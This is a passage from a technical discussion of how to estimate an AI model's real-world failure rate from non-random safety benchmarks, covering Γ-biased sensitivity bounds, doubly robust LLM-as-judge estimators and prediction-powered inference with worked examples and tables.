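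Classifier weights also become unusable when the two samples barely overlap. In *OTROPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) study a related case, in which people have graded an old model's responses and a developer wants to evaluate a new model on the same distribution of prompts. They represent each prompt and response as a point, with similar meanings close together, and choose weights that make the graded points match the new ones with as little total movement as possible. In simulations with weak overlap, this gave smaller errors than methods based on density ratios.

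A developer could try the same approach on prompts, but it would produce weights even if the nearest graded prompt were a poor match. Prompts with similar meanings can also differ in risk. In the earlier experiment with reworded queries, one rewording raised Phi-4's probability of a harmful response about 200,000-fold.

### Putting a limit on the selection

Instead of estimating the selection, a developer can assume that it was no stronger than some limit and work out the range of deployment risks that are still possible. Sahoo and colleagues call their version Γ-biased sampling, where Γ is a number of at least 1. In its simpler form, no item's chance of entering the sample is more than Γ times the average chance or less than 1/Γ of it:

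$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \le \frac{\omega(z)}{\Omega} \le \Gamma$$

Importance weights are the inverse of this ratio, so they also lie between 1/Γ and Γ. If $f$ is the failure rate in a very large sample, the deployment risk $R$ must satisfy

$$\max\left(\frac{f}{\Gamma},\ 1-\Gamma(1-f)\right) \le R \le \min\left(\Gamma f,\ 1-\frac{1-f}{\Gamma}\right)$$

The second term on each side applies the same limit to the acceptable responses, and it matters only when failures are common. With Γ = 3, an observed failure rate of 1% implies a deployment risk between 0.33% and 3%. This value of Γ allows one item to be up to nine times as likely as another to enter the sample, because each item's chance of selection can be up to three times the average or as little as a third of it.

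The range does not account for sampling error. If the 1% came from 10 failures in 1,000 responses, the 95% confidence interval for $f$ would be about 0.5% to 1.8%, and the range for the deployment risk would widen to about 0.16% to 5.5%.

The simple form is almost useless for a benchmark with a deliberately uneven mix of prompts. In the equal-thirds benchmark with hard dangerous prompts, dangerous prompts that cause a failure are 100 times as common as in traffic, so Γ must be at least 100. The benchmark's failure rate of 20.7% then implies only that the deployment risk is between 0.2% and 99.2%.

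Sahoo and colleagues prefer a conditional form, which lets selection depend on observed features to any extent and limits only the part of selection that those features do not explain. If the developer knows each prompt type's share of traffic, they can apply the formula to each type separately. With Γ = 3, the failure rate on dangerous prompts lies between 20% and 87%, and the deployment risk between 0.29% and 1.68%. The true deployment risk of 0.47% is inside this range, while category weights alone gave 0.87% with no indication of the error.

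The conclusions then depend on Γ, which we cannot estimate from the benchmark. Any particular value is hard to justify for prompts that people wrote. These prompts were not selected from traffic, so Γ can only limit the ratio of how often writers produce each kind of prompt to how often users do. If no writer thought of a kind of request that users make, the ratio is zero, and no finite Γ allows for that.

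Statisticians often compare the unknown selection with selection on features they can measure. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly uses an assumed strength of omitted variables to bound a language model's performance. A developer might find, for example, that leaving prompt language out of the weights changes them by at most a factor of 2, and assume that no unmeasured feature would change them more. This assumption is reasonable for a survey but weak for a benchmark whose writers were trying to make the model fail, because they selected most strongly for difficulty, which the developer cannot measure in advance.

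Past releases offer better evidence for choosing Γ. For the four models that Williams and colleagues tested, the failure rate for sexual content on Challenging Prompts was between 44 and 125 times the rate in production. Much of this gap arises because production traffic includes conversations that have nothing to do with sex. If 5.93% of ChatGPT queries involved sexual content, as in WildChat, and all the production failures occurred in those queries, Challenging Prompts would overstate the failure rate within the category by a factor of 2.6 to 7.4. Γ = 3 would then have been too small for three of the four models. If the share were only 1%, a Γ of 2.3 would have been enough for all of them. A developer who chooses Γ this way therefore needs an accurate traffic share as well as the production failure rates used to calibrate benchmark scores on past releases.

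A developer who cannot defend a particular value of Γ can still ask how large it would have to be to change a decision. If the developer would delay a release at a risk of 5%, and the observed rate is 1%, the benchmark would have to understate the risk by a factor of 5. That is implausible for a set that favours failures, which probably overstates the risk, but it may be plausible for a set of old attacks that the developer has trained against.

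A small random sample can replace part of the guesswork about selection with evidence, though the evidence is imprecise. Suppose the developer draws 20 dangerous prompts at random from traffic and the model fails on 4 (20%), compared with 60% in the benchmark. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate on dangerous prompts in traffic is about 6% to 44%, so the benchmark overstates that rate by a factor of about 1.4 to 10.

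### Correcting a large chosen sample with a smaller random one

Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, combine a biased sample that people have graded with a target sample that they have not. They train one model to predict the human grade, $\hat\mu$, and another to estimate the importance weights, $\hat w$. For $N$ traffic items $x_i$ and $n$ benchmark items $x'_j$ with grades $B_j$, the estimate is

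$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat\mu(x_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\hat w(x'_j)\left[B_j - \hat\mu(x'_j)\right]$$

The first part of the estimator averages the predicted grades over traffic. The second weights the predictor's errors on the benchmark to match traffic. Statisticians call the estimator doubly robust because it is accurate if either the predictor or the weights are accurate. The equal-thirds benchmark illustrates this when its prompts are representative within each type.

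| Predicted failure rates | Weights | Average prediction in traffic | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for each type | All equal to 1 (wrong) | 0.47% | 0 | 0.47% |
| 1% for every prompt (wrong) | Correct | 1% | −0.53% | 0.47% |
| 1% for every prompt (wrong) | All equal to 1 (wrong) | 1% | +6.37% | 7.37% |

More generally, the bias is a sum of products. Shi and colleagues use the same identity, which in the notation for benchmarks is

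$$\sum_x q(x)\,\left[w(x)-\hat w(x)\right]\left[\hat\mu(x)-r(x)\right]$$

Because the two models' errors multiply, two small errors produce a very small one. Guerdan and colleagues require only that the product of these errors shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{N}$ in large samples, so each model's error can shrink fairly slowly.

They tested the method on one artificial dataset and two built from real conversations, PRISM and DICES. In PRISM, the graded conversations were about controversial topics and the target conversations were unguided. GPT-5's ratings were used in place of human ones. In DICES, people had rated how harmful the responses were, and the graded conversations involved one type of harm while the target conversations involved several. The table shows how often each method's 95% confidence interval contained the true average rating.

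| Method | Artificial data | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the biased grades | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Estimated weights alone | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Predictions corrected without weights (RePPI) | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, weights from separate models | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

The best version came fairly close to 95% coverage on realistic text, where estimated weights alone almost always failed. The two doubly robust versions on DICES show that how the developer estimates the weights matters a great deal. The predictor also used ratings from a language model told to answer as a person with given characteristics. Coverage on the two realistic datasets was adequate when these ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.65 or higher. The best actual model Guerdan and colleagues tried on DICES reached 0.43.

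Double robustness doesn't protect against selection on a characteristic that neither model uses. Guerdan and colleagues assume that items with the same recorded characteristics have the same distribution of grades in both samples. If the benchmark's dangerous prompts fail 60% of the time and the models use only the type of prompt, the predictor learns a 60% failure rate for dangerous prompts, its errors on the benchmark average zero, and the estimate is again 0.87%.

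The remedy is to grade some of the traffic. With careful grades $B_k$ for a random sample of $m$ traffic items, the developer can measure the predictor's errors there instead of on the benchmark:

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat\mu(x_i) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left[B_k - \hat\mu(x_k)\right]$$

This is prediction-powered inference, one of the methods that Guerdan and colleagues set out to improve. They object that it fails when the graded sample is biased, but a random sample avoids that problem. In the example, the average prediction is 0.87% and the average error in traffic is −0.40 percentage points, so the estimate is 0.47%. The developer doesn't need weights or need to know how the benchmark was chosen, as long as the benchmark affects only the predictor.

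However, the benchmark may add little precision. If its failure rate for each type is correct, using these rates as predictions reduces the variance by only about 9% compared with the graded random sample alone. If it gives 60% for dangerous prompts, the variance rises by 25%, so the developer would do better to ignore the benchmark than to use its rates unadjusted. Multiplying those predictions by a third restores nearly all of the 9% reduction.

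A predictor that uses the model's response can do much better than one that uses only the type of prompt. Suppose an automated grader has marked a very large sample of traffic, and its grades differ from careful human grades on one response in 1,000. The developer would then need about 4,500 careful grades, instead of 21,000, to estimate a deployment risk of 0.47% with a relative standard error of 10%. A chosen benchmark is well suited to training such a grader because it contains many failures.

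Taking the same grader's verdicts at face value would make very rare failures harder to measure. Extremist content appeared in 4.6 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, while this grader would make about 100 mistakes per 100,000. The number of careful grades needed would rise from about 2 million to nearly 50 million. The developer would do better to have people check a sample of the replies that the grader flags and a random sample of the rest, as in the stratified design for flagged traffic.
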